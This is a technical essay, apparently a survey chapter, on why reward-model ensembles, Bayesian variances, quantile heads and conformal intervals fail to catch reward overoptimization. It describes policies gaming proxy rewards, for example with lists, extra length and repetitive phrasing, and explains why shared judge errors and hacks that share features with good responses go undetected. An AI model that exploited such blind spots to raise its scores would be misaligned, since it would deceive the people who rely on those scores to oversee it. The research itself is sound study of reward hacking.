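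## Errors that every ensemble member shares

Judges from different developers may still make the same mistakes. How much an ensemble helps depends on the correlation between its members' errors. Afrin and Shihab derive this dependence and show which part of the error appears as disagreement between members.

### Splitting the error in two

Suppose k members score a response whose true quality is $q$, and the score from member $j$ is $q + e_j$. Each error averages zero over the responses to a prompt and has variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two members' errors is $\rho$. The error of the mean score is the average of the k errors, $\bar e$. Its variance is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

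$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \rho\,\frac{k-1}{k}\right)$$

Disagreement $D$ is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. True quality is the same in every score and cancels out, so only the errors matter. The expected disagreement is whatever remains of $\sigma^2$ after subtracting the variance of the mean's error:

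$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{k-1}{k}$$

With five members, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the mean's error has variance 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, and the expected disagreement is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Averaging removes the 0.4 that appears as disagreement and leaves the 0.6 that optimization can exploit. The ensemble's effective size, which is the number of independent models whose mean would have the same error variance, is $k/(1+(k-1)\rho)$, or 1.67 here.

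The table extends the earlier Gaussian example to ensembles, with best-of-1,000 choosing the response with the highest mean score.

| Members | Correlation | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Effective size | Overstatement, best of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
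| 5 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.09 | 2.15 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.96 | 1.35 |

When the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, going from five members to 50 helps little, because the effective size cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is 2 here. Among the five-member ensembles, the one whose members disagree most has the most reliable mean, and the one whose members disagree least is barely better than a single model.

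Disagreement does not identify the overrated response in this example either. With five members and a correlation of 0.5, the chosen response is overrated by 1.54 on average, and five-sixths of that comes from error that all members share. Its expected disagreement is still 0.4, the same as for any other response, because the members' deviations from the ensemble mean are independent of that mean when errors are Gaussian. High disagreement may be a useful warning in real reward models if shared and individual errors both grow on unfamiliar text. Gleave and Irving's weak correlations suggest that the two kinds of error are only loosely linked, at least on ordinary summaries.

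### What adding members can achieve

The convergence theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues also covers the optimistic case, in which the average over all possible training runs equals the true reward. In that case, the gap in true reward between optimizing the ensemble's mean and optimizing the true reward itself shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of members, so quadrupling the number of members halves the bound on the gap.

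The bound also contains a constant that depends on how strongly the policy is optimized. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the constant can be as large as $e^{2/\tau}/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the weight on the KL penalty. That is 7.4 at $\tau = 1$ and about 4.9 billion at $\tau = 0.1$. This is a worst case, and the real gap may be far smaller, but under strong optimization the theorem gives no useful limit for any practical number of ensemble members. The paper includes no experiments on ensembles.

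The premise about the average is the one that fails in practice. Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seeds can be independent draws, as the theorem requires, but their average can still be far from the true reward.

One source of this bias is the pretrained model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models trained from different base models, with identical data and settings, kept value biases from their base models, so ensemble members built on the same base model would likely share those biases.

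Gaps in the comparison data can also cause shared errors. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, labellers compare helpful answers with each other and refusals with each other, but never a helpful answer with a refusal. Adding 5 points to every helpful answer and subtracting 5 from every refusal would change no predicted choice in the training data, so the training loss cannot correct this offset, however many labels of this kind are collected. If the offset comes from a pretrained model that all the members share, every member will have roughly the same offset.

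### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

In the earlier table of invented scores, all five members scored one answer between 2.9 and 3.3, although its true reward was 1.0. If its true reward were 3.1, the members could have given exactly the same scores, and every one of them would be right to within 0.2. Nothing in the five numbers distinguishes the two cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that this holds in general:

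1. Write each member's score as true quality plus error, $q + e_j$.
2. Take any quantity $h$ that varies between responses and averages zero over them, such as a bonus for lists. Call $q + h$ the true quality and $e_j - h$ the error of member $j$.
3. The two still add up to $q + e_j$, so no score has changed. But the error of the mean has changed from $\bar e$ to $\bar e - h$.

If every ensemble member gives high scores to replies with lists, people may like lists, or every member may overrate them. The scores would be the same in both cases, and so would any statistic computed from them alone. Adding members or improving the combining rule cannot help, because both methods use only the scores. People therefore found the habits that persisted despite Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, such as filling replies with lists, only by looking at the outputs or using another judge.

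Telling whether ensemble members agree because a response is good or because they share an error requires either outside information or an assumption. *CARE* (2026) assumes that judges' scores result from a hidden quality plus hidden confounders, such as a liking for some surface feature, and estimates the quality without labels. Its estimates depend on this assumed structure, which cannot be fully checked using the scores alone.

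### Measuring quality from outside

The best outside measure is an exact check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. For open-ended writing, developers usually have only another fallible judge. Suppose this judge's score is true quality plus noise, and the noise is independent of the members' errors. Subtracting the judge's score from each member's score gives that member's apparent error. The same noise enters every apparent error, so it looks like an error that the members share. If the noise has variance 0.4, the mean's error variance in the five-member example appears to be 1.0 instead of 0.6. The noise does not change the disagreement between members, so measuring disagreement cannot reveal the problem.

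A second outside judge can keep judge noise from inflating the estimate. Subtracting each judge's score from the ensemble's mean score gives two apparent errors for every response. If the judges' noise terms are independent of each other and of the members' errors, the noise averages out of the covariance between the two apparent errors, leaving the variance of $\bar e$. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance was 0.625. One outside judge with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two gave 0.623.

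The correction fails if the outside judges share the members' errors. In the five-member example, 0.5 of the 0.6 comes from shared error and 0.1 from individual errors. Suppose one outside judge makes 20% of the shared error and the other makes 40%. Subtracting their scores then removes part of the shared error, and the estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.34. This makes the ensemble look better than it is, whereas using a single judge with independent noise makes it look worse.

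*A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) derives a way to estimate how much the outside judges share the members' errors. The method needs at least two members and two outside judges, and it assumes that a single common factor accounts for everything the errors have in common. Both real panels in the paper, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, failed a check of this assumption, so there is no valid estimate for either. A bias that affects members and outside judges equally would still count as quality, as the relabelling argument implies.

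Choosing outside judges from different model families does not guarantee that they are independent, or even that they agree on quality. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside reward models, one built on Llama and one on Mistral. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Pairing a reward model with an exact check is more credible, but some tasks have no exact check.

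### How much selection can exploit

The variance of the mean's error also limits how much best-of-n can overstate quality. Suppose the tails of $\bar e$ are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $v$. Afrin and Shihab prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{overstatement}] \le \sqrt{2v\log n}$$

plus any constant offset in the scores for that prompt, which does not affect the choice. The error of the chosen response cannot exceed the largest of the n errors, and the right-hand side bounds the expected value of that largest error. The chosen response's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice this amount on average.

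With $v = 0.6$, the limit is 2.04 for n = 32 and 2.88 for n = 1,000. The actual overstatement in the Gaussian example is 1.54 for n = 1,000. The limit grows slowly with n, but adding members lowers it only slightly. At a correlation of 0.5, going from five members to infinitely many reduces it by 9%.

The bound has two demanding conditions. The first is that the errors have light tails, which knowing their variance does not establish. A few responses with enormous errors could break the bound. The second concerns adaptive search, in which earlier scores influence what the search tries next. The bound still holds if, given everything seen so far, the next candidate's error averages zero and has tails within the same limit. Reinforcement learning can easily violate this condition. Once lists have scored well, the policy writes more of them, and if the ensemble members overrate lists, the next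 response's expected error is positive. Afrin and Shihab therefore do not apply the bound to unrestricted policy training.

### The audit of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab first tested ensembles of up to four reward models, built on DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral, with a Llama-based reward model as the outside judge. Two small language models generated the responses. The four-member ensemble had an effective size of 1.56 with one generator and 1.49 with the other. Since noise in a single outside judge looks like shared error, the true effective sizes may be higher. Increasing the ensemble from one member to four lowered the overstatement in best-of-32 from 1.19 to 0.80 with one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with the other. The shortfall from the best available response fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

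A second test used GSM8K, where solutions are checked against exact answers instead of by an outside judge. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and five reward models scored them. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had at least one correct solution among the 32. Choosing by the plain mean of the scores gave a correct solution for 12 problems. The minimum, a disagreement penalty and a weighting based on error covariances each gave one for 13, the method from *CARE* for 11, and the best single reward model for nine. None of the differences from the mean were statistically significant.

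Five reward models together chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and they overstated quality less. But the test is too weak to show that the rule for combining models never matters. It covered one task and one small generator, which solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, and several rules differed from the mean by a single problem. Best-of-32 also corresponds to at most 2.5 nats, far less optimization than produced the declines in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

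The audit also tried to use the theory to guarantee a limit on the error for a real task. The method takes pairs of solutions to the same problem, uses exact answers and an outside reward model to estimate the variance of the mean's error, and adds a margin for sampling error. The median estimate was 0.017, but with 80 pairs the margin was 0.61, about 36 times as large. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, rule and n, the resulting limit was valid but no tighter than the range of the scores already implied. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reducing it to 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs, as many as Gao and colleagues used in their whole training set. A program can check that many mathematics answers with little compute, but labels for open-ended writing would cost far more and would themselves contain errors.

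### How strongly judges' errors correlate

Other measurements suggest that low effective sizes are common among model judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between errors was 0.39 and the effective size was 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%), while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached 94%. Better methods of combining the judges' answers closed at most 11% of this gap, even with access to the correct answers.

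Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the pattern also appears elsewhere. Kohli found an effective size of 2.0 on pairs of responses too. He also cites Kim and colleagues, who found in 2025 that language models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured correlations on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an effective size of 3.5. In a separate comparison, two judges that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The table compares three other panels on the same 400 pairs.

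| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Effective size | Majority-vote accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three frontier models (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three frontier judges come from different developers, yet their errors are the most strongly correlated. They are also by far the most accurate panel of their size. Effective size measures how much a panel's errors overlap but doesn't count them, so choosing the panel with the highest effective size would sacrifice some accuracy on this dataset. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel had the most accurate majority vote.

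A measured correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues reversed the reference labels on 20% of 2,000 pairs, choosing pairs where judges biased by response order already favoured the response that the new label marked as wrong. The majority vote was wrong on almost all the reversed pairs, but the correlation between votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective size rose from 3.4 to 6.0.

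These studies used fixed test items. Optimizing a policy against a panel's mean score pushes it toward responses that the whole panel overrates, so effective panel sizes measured beforehand may be too high.

### What a shared error does to a policy

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, traced how an error shared by the judges passed to the policies trained on their verdicts. They used reinforcement learning to teach two language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. At their default settings the judges accepted many wrong answers, so Yue and Vance made them stricter. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

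The judges were less sure about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia, than about present-day ones. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about former states in the training set. The larger model then refused to answer 98% of the new questions about former states that it had answered correctly before training. Editing a copy of another judge's verdicts by hand confirmed the cause. Changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers from accepted to rejected raised the refusal rate from 31% to 97%.

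Using a panel of judges did not prevent this. When one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of three judges from other developers also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time. A majority vote of five equally strict judges rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. Models trained with an answer key refused to name at most 2% of these capitals. Overall accuracy and the rate of "I don't know" did not reveal the problem, because random rejections of the same strictness produced similar figures.

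## Uncertainty from a single reward model

Ensembles need several reward models, but a single one can also produce an uncertainty estimate, often with little more computation than it takes to score the response. Papers use the word "uncertainty" for two different quantities. Some methods measure how far a response lies from the training data in the reward model's own features. Others add outputs that predict how much people's ratings vary.

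### Distance from the training features

Most of a reward model is a network that turns a prompt and response into a vector of features $\phi$, typically a few thousand numbers. The final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the score is $\theta^\top\phi$. A Bayesian last layer leaves the features fixed and treats the weights $\theta$ as uncertain. The calculation has four steps:

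1. Assume, before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$.
2. Find the weights that best fit the comparisons under this assumption.
3. Measure how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from those values. For the Bradley-Terry model, this curvature is the matrix

$$\Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\delta_i\delta_i^\top$$

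where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and $p_i$ is the predicted chance of preferring the first.

4. Treat the plausible weights as a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, which is the Laplace approximation. The score of a new response then has variance

$$u^2 = \phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi$$

A developer inverts $\Sigma$ once. After that, computing the uncertainty for a response with 4,096 features takes about 17 million multiplications, far fewer than the billions a large network needs to compute the features.

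Suppose, for example, that there are two features, the amount of relevant detail and the use of lists, both relative to a reference answer to the same prompt. In 99 comparisons the two responses differ by one unit of detail, and in three others by one unit of lists. If $\lambda = 1$ and we replace every $p_i(1-p_i)$ with 1 for simplicity, $\Sigma$ has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the variance is $\phi_1^2/100 + \phi_2^2/4$.

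| Answer | Detail | Lists | Variance | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Somewhat more detailed | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Somewhat more lists | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Far more detailed | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Far more of both | 10 | 10 | 26 | 5.1 |
| Somewhat more detailed, with invented facts | 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The variance is a squared distance that gives less weight to directions labellers have often compared. Two units of lists give the same variance as ten units of detail. The last answer is the dangerous one because these features do not measure whether the detail is true, so it gets the same score and the same small variance as an honest answer.

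The variance also does not depend on whether the labels were correct. Reversing every label in the training set would flip the sign of the weights and leave $\Sigma$ unchanged.

### Testing the distance on optimized responses

In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) extended the same calculation beyond the last layer to the weights of a LoRA adapter. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, replaces $\phi$ with the gradient of the score, which is how much the score would change if each adapter weight moved slightly. They trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on labels from the 7-billion-parameter AlpacaFarm gold model that Coste and colleagues had used, then drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

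When best-of-n selected responses by the proxy score alone, their gold score began to fall at large n. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the proxy score improved the gold score considerably, and subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation worked about as well. The penalty grew with n, as expected if stronger selection picks less familiar responses. An ordinary ensemble did better than the single model, and an ensemble whose members each had a Laplace variance did better than both.

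In one of the paper's examples of extreme overoptimization, a policy trained by reinforcement learning was asked for a company that gives back to the community and produced a long string of phrases about ensuring quality and integrity. The proxy reward was 7.1 and the gold score was −0.9. Repetitive text like this should be easy for a distance measure to detect. The paper's experiments, like those of Coste and colleagues, could not reveal hacks that also earned high gold scores.

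Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used only the last layer and followed the estimate during PPO. They prove that, with a chosen probability, the error of the score is at most

$$b\sqrt{\phi^\top M^{-1}\phi} + \text{constant}$$

for an infinitely wide network. They drop the constant when comparing responses, which leaves a ranking by distance rather than an interval with known coverage.

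Their matrix $M$ sums $\phi\phi^\top$ over individual responses, whereas $\Sigma$ uses the differences within pairs. This matters in the earlier example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, where labellers never compare a helpful answer with a refusal. Both kinds of response are common in the training data, so the direction between them looks well covered in $M$. In $\Sigma$ that direction has almost no data, so the variance of a comparison between an answer and a refusal is correctly large.

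Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter gold model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy on dialogue and Reddit summaries. They recorded samples every 10 PPO steps and found that the distance rose as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models tracked the gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five models did not fix this.

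This evidence is more relevant than a test on fixed data because the responses came from a policy that was being optimized. But the gap and the distance both grew over training, and any quantity that rises with the number of steps would also correlate with the gap. The correlation therefore does not show that the distance can identify the overrated responses within a single step, which a penalty on individual responses requires.

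Penalizing the distance did help in a separate test with reward models trained on human preferences, where GPT-4 and human labellers compared the resulting policies. The penalized policy beat plain PPO on 33.5% of dialogue prompts and lost on 27.0%. On summaries, it won 50% and lost 30%. It also beat a policy penalized by the disagreement of three 3-billion-parameter models, winning 64% of the summary comparisons and losing 26%. Some of that advantage may come from the larger reward model's better scores.

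### Heads that predict a mean and a variance

A reward model can also have an output layer, or head, that returns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ instead of one score. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained such a head on numerical ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. For a rating $R$, maximum likelihood training minimizes

$$\frac{(R-\mu)^2}{2s^2} + \log s$$

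For responses of a given kind, the best $s^2$ is the average squared gap between the ratings and the prediction. If half the raters give 2 and half give 4, the head should return a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. More ratings would not change that, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. The loss contains no term for responses unlike the training data, so $s$ is extrapolated there and could as easily be too small as too large.

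The variance can lose even this meaning, depending on the loss. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a score from the predicted distribution and minimizing its squared error. On average that error is $(\mu-R)^2 + s^2$, so training always pushes $s$ towards zero, and in practice it shrank to about 0.01. Yet this version scored 92.9 on RewardBench, while the version trained by maximum likelihood scored 91.7. Selecting the more accurate version would therefore have meant selecting the less informative variance. Lou and colleagues used the maximum likelihood version for their tests of uncertainty.

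One test used multiplications of random numbers, such as 233 × 6,124, to imitate unfamiliar inputs. The predicted variance was much larger on these than on ordinary conversations. The three printed examples all have correct answers, and none resembles what a policy writes when it is exploiting a reward model. A more useful test, on 2,000 held-out prompts, showed that the reward model was more accurate when the most uncertain cases were excluded.

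Using the variance during training also improved the policy. Without a penalty, a policy trained with PPO beat its starting model 60.2% of the time, as judged by GPT-4. Penalizing responses whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold raised this figure at all three thresholds tried. In another experiment, the policy learned from pairs of its own responses that the reward model had ranked. Training on every pair gave poor results, but discarding the more uncertain half produced a better policy than using a reward model matched to the starting policy. Removing noisy pairs could explain much of this gain, even if the variance detected no reward hacking.

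*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary comparisons, without numerical ratings, to fit a mean and variance for each response's reward. The model generalizes Bradley-Terry by letting each reward vary, which pulls predicted preferences towards 50%. But comparisons constrain the variance only indirectly. A gap of 1 between two fixed rewards predicts a 73% preference, and so does a gap of 3 between two mean rewards whose variances add up to about 20. Only the pattern over many comparisons can distinguish these cases.

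Sun and colleagues then define uncertainty through the overlap between reward distributions, measured by the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. In their tests, this estimate identified both inconsistent labels and unfamiliar inputs significantly better than earlier methods. This suggests that a variance head can be informative about new inputs in practice, although its training does not require this.

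A separate output for confidence has similar limits. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, give the reward model $N$ example comparisons as context and train it to return a utility and a confidence for each response. For a pair of responses, the utilities set the mean of a Beta distribution over the probability that one is preferred to the other, and the confidences set its concentration. They prove that the concentration minimizing the training loss is $2 + N/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a constant in the loss. This value doesn't depend on the responses, so the model can report lower confidence for an unusual response only where its output departs from this optimum.

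### Heads that predict quantiles

A mean and a variance cannot distinguish ratings that cluster around 3 from ratings split between two camps with the same mean and spread. Quantile heads describe the shape of the distribution. For the 90% quantile, the training loss penalizes each point of underprediction nine times as much as each point of overprediction, so the prediction settles where about 10% of the ratings lie above it.

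In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, Dorka (2024) trained linear heads on the features of a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model. Each of 19 attributes, including helpfulness and safety, had 19 heads, which predicted quantiles from 5% to 95%. A small network used the prompt to set each attribute's weight in the final distribution. The average of this distribution scored 91.2 on RewardBench, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts one number per attribute.

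Dorka describes the spread as aleatoric uncertainty and uses it to avoid responses that some people would hate. The policy's reward is the average of $-e^{-\lambda r}$ over the predicted quantiles, where $\lambda$ sets how heavily low values count. At $\lambda = 1$, a response that every rater scores 3 gets −0.05, while one that half the raters score 1 and half score 5 gets −0.19, although both average 3. Compared with a policy trained on the average, one trained on this reward had higher predicted values at the 5% to 25% quantiles and a similar average. But these values came from the same quantile model that supplied the reward, so the policy could have raised those quantiles by exploiting the model's errors.

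Interval methods can use held-out labels to correct the width of the predicted ranges, but the heads alone guarantee no coverage.

### What the features leave out

The methods respond differently to the same responses, and neither kind covers every case:

| Response | Distance-based variance | Variance or quantile head |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar, and people agree | Small | Narrow |
| Familiar, but people disagree | Small | Wide |
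| Unfamiliar in a way the features represent | Large | Depends on how the head extrapolates |
| A hack with the same features as a good response | Small | Same as for the good response |

The bottom row follows from the design because every head on a fixed network takes only $\phi$ as input. Two responses with the same $\phi$ therefore get the same score, variance and quantiles, however good the head is. Laplace-LoRA is less restricted because it uses gradients from earlier layers, but it can still miss differences that barely affect those gradients.

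A hack can also go unnoticed when its features are unusual. Suppose 10,000 comparisons involve responses that differ by one unit of length, and labellers slightly prefer the longer one. The simplified formula gives a standard deviation of only $10/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.1$ for an answer ten units longer than the reference. The comparisons determine the slope precisely near the training data, and the reward model extends it in a straight line. People may stop liking extra length after two units, but the variance doesn't account for this because it covers only uncertainty about the slope. Policies that exploit a preference for length, like those in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, could therefore receive high rewards with low estimated uncertainty.

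### Comparing the methods directly

Most of these papers introduce one method and compare it with a few others in their own setting. Yang, Stante and colleagues (2026), in *RewardUQ*, trained and tested four methods under the same conditions:

- A Bayesian linear head on fixed features, with the $p_i(1-p_i)$ weights left out to save computation.
- An ensemble of 20 small neural-network heads on fixed features.
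- An ensemble of eight LoRA adapters.
- Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random features before the output layer and measures how much the reward changes over 20 repetitions. The reward here is implicit: it comes from how much more probable a response has become in a language model trained directly on preferences.

Each method gives a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which form an interval $r \pm \beta u$. A prediction about a pair counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses do not overlap. With $T$ correct and $F$ wrong predictions, of which $CT$ and $CF$ are confident, the ranking score is

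$$RS_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T+\alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F+\alpha T}$$

It rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. At $\alpha = 0$ only the rates of confidence among correct and wrong predictions matter, and larger values give accuracy more influence. The comparison uses $\alpha = 0.2$. Three invented reward models, each tested on 1,000 pairs, show the trade-off:

| Reward model | Correct (confident) | Wrong (confident) | Ranking score |
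| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 800 (500) | 200 (40) | 0.48 |
| Bold | 700 (600) | 300 (100) | 0.56 |
| Intervals of zero width | 800 (800) | 200 (200) | 0.40 |

The bold model ranks first although it is less accurate than the cautious one and makes 2.5 times as many confident mistakes. That may suit a developer choosing which data to label, but the model could be a bad choice for best-of-n, where a single confidently overrated response can be selected over better ones.

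The tests used three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and RewardBench for evaluation. The starting models were general-purpose Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models of 0.6 to 8 billion, which had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. Because the adapter ensemble and dropout take a lot of compute, they were tested only on models of up to 4 billion parameters.

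The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of small heads when trained on the UltraFeedback dataset. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods with fixed features did much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general-purpose model, they did worse than the adapter ensemble and dropout. This fits the formula for distance, which can only be as informative as the features. The best-performing variances therefore left out uncertainty about the features, which were learned from 26 million comparisons but treated as known exactly.

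Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The intervals had an average bound error below 0.04 in *RewardUQ*'s tests, which suggests good calibration, but this measure counts only bounds that are too tight. An interval wide enough to cover every possibility would have an error of zero.

The comparison stops before reinforcement learning so that the quirks of a training algorithm don't obscure the quality of the estimates, but this means it does not show which method works best under optimization. The RewardBench responses were not selected for high scores under the reward model being tested. A method could separate reliable from unreliable predictions on these pairs and still give small uncertainties to the few responses that best-of-1,000 would choose. A direct test would check whether, among responses to the same prompt that have equally high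 proxy rewards, people find the more uncertain ones worse.

Sun and colleagues used their estimate in reinforcement learning by penalizing uncertainty. The policy kept improving for more steps than with an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, and its win rate was the highest of the methods they compared. Performance on test sets still declined eventually. Their definition of uncertainty could contribute to this decline because it depends on how much the score distributions of different responses overlap. For two distributions with a standard deviation of 1, the overlap is 1 when the means are equal and 0.14 when they are four points apart. A response whose score has risen far above the others can therefore look more certain, even if its predicted variance is unchanged.

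## Conformal intervals for rewards and how selection breaks them

Ensembles, Laplace variances and quantile heads all measure uncertainty, but none of them guarantees that an interval will contain the true reward at the stated rate. Conformal prediction adds this guarantee by using a trained reward model's errors on held-out labels to set the interval's width. It works for any reward model and any error distribution, but it assumes that the held-out examples and the new ones are exchangeable, and choosing responses by their score breaks that assumption.

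### The split conformal recipe

The most common version, split conformal prediction, keeps the training data and the calibration set separate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe it for any predictor. For a reward model with score $r(x,y)$ and a response with true reward $q$, the steps are:

1. Train the reward model, then leave it fixed.
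2. Collect a calibration set of $m$ responses with known true rewards, and compute the error $S_i = |q_i - r(x_i,y_i)|$ for each.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sort the errors, and let $w$ be the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
4. Give each new response the interval $r(x,y) \pm w$.

With $m = 500$ calibration responses and $\alpha = 0.1$, $(m+1)(1-\alpha)$ is 450.9, which rounds up to $k = 451$, so $w$ is the 451st smallest error. If that error is 1.4, a response with a score of 6 gets an interval from 4.6 to 7.4. With eight or fewer calibration responses, $k$ is larger than $m$ and the interval has to be infinite.

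The proof of coverage needs only a ranking argument. Suppose no two errors are equal, and place the new response's error among the $m$ calibration errors. If the $m+1$ examples are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $m+1$. The interval contains the true reward exactly when the new error is at most $w$. That happens when fewer than $k$ calibration errors are smaller than the new one, which means that its rank is $k$ or lower. Therefore

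$$P\big(q \in [\,r(x,y)-w,\; r(x,y)+w\,]\big) = \frac{k}{m+1} \ge 1-\alpha$$

In the example this is 451/501, or 90.02%. Ties can only raise it.

Because the proof uses only ranks, it applies to bad reward models too. A model that returned random scores would still get 90% coverage, with very wide intervals. The proof also holds if each error is divided by an uncertainty estimate $u(x,y)$, such as an ensemble's standard deviation. The interval is then $r(x,y) \pm w\,u(x,y)$, so its width varies with $u$. The width must vary to affect optimization, because a constant width would leave the ranking unchanged. But coverage would be 90% even if $u$ were pure noise, so good coverage is not evidence that the intervals are wider where the scores are less accurate.

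### Coverage is an average over responses

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets and over new responses. Coverage varies little between calibration sets once they are large. For independent examples without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage from a given calibration set follows a Beta distribution. At $\alpha = 0.1$, its standard deviation is 4.2 percentage points with 50 calibration responses and 1.3 points with 500.

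Averaging over responses is a bigger problem, because it can hide low coverage on hard prompts. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found this when using conformal prediction to delete doubtful claims from a language model's answers. The remaining text was substantially less likely to be correct on subjects that the model's training data probably covered thinly.

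A developer can fix this for a few known groups, such as medical and legal prompts, by calibrating a separate interval width for each. Conditional coverage, meaning 90% coverage for each individual prompt and response, would be ideal. But Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees this for every possible data distribution must return an infinitely long interval at least 90% of the time.

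Suppose that one example in a billion is any given response with an arbitrary reward, such as 1,000. A calibration set of ordinary size will almost certainly not include that example, so the method will return the same interval as it would without it. Yet conditional coverage requires the interval for that response to contain 1,000 at least 90% of the time. The same argument works for every other reward, so the interval has to contain all of them. Text is discrete, so responses can repeat, but calibrating separately for each response would take at least nine labelled copies of it, and long responses almost never repeat.

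Reward hacks are a small group that nobody has identified in advance, so ordinary coverage guarantees very little about them. If 1% of responses are hacks and the intervals miss the true reward for every one, overall coverage can still be 90%.

### Preference data do not contain the reward

Step 2 of the recipe requires the true reward of every calibration response, which preference data never include. The labeller who preferred the answer naming Cyril Ramaphosa recorded only that it was better, not by how much.

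One can also apply the recipe to the outcomes themselves, which gives each pair a prediction set containing "A wins", "B wins" or both. But these sets mix epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If A's true reward is 0.85 higher than B's, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will prefer A 70% of the time. A developer who knew that gap exactly would still have to include both outcomes to reach 90% coverage on such pairs.

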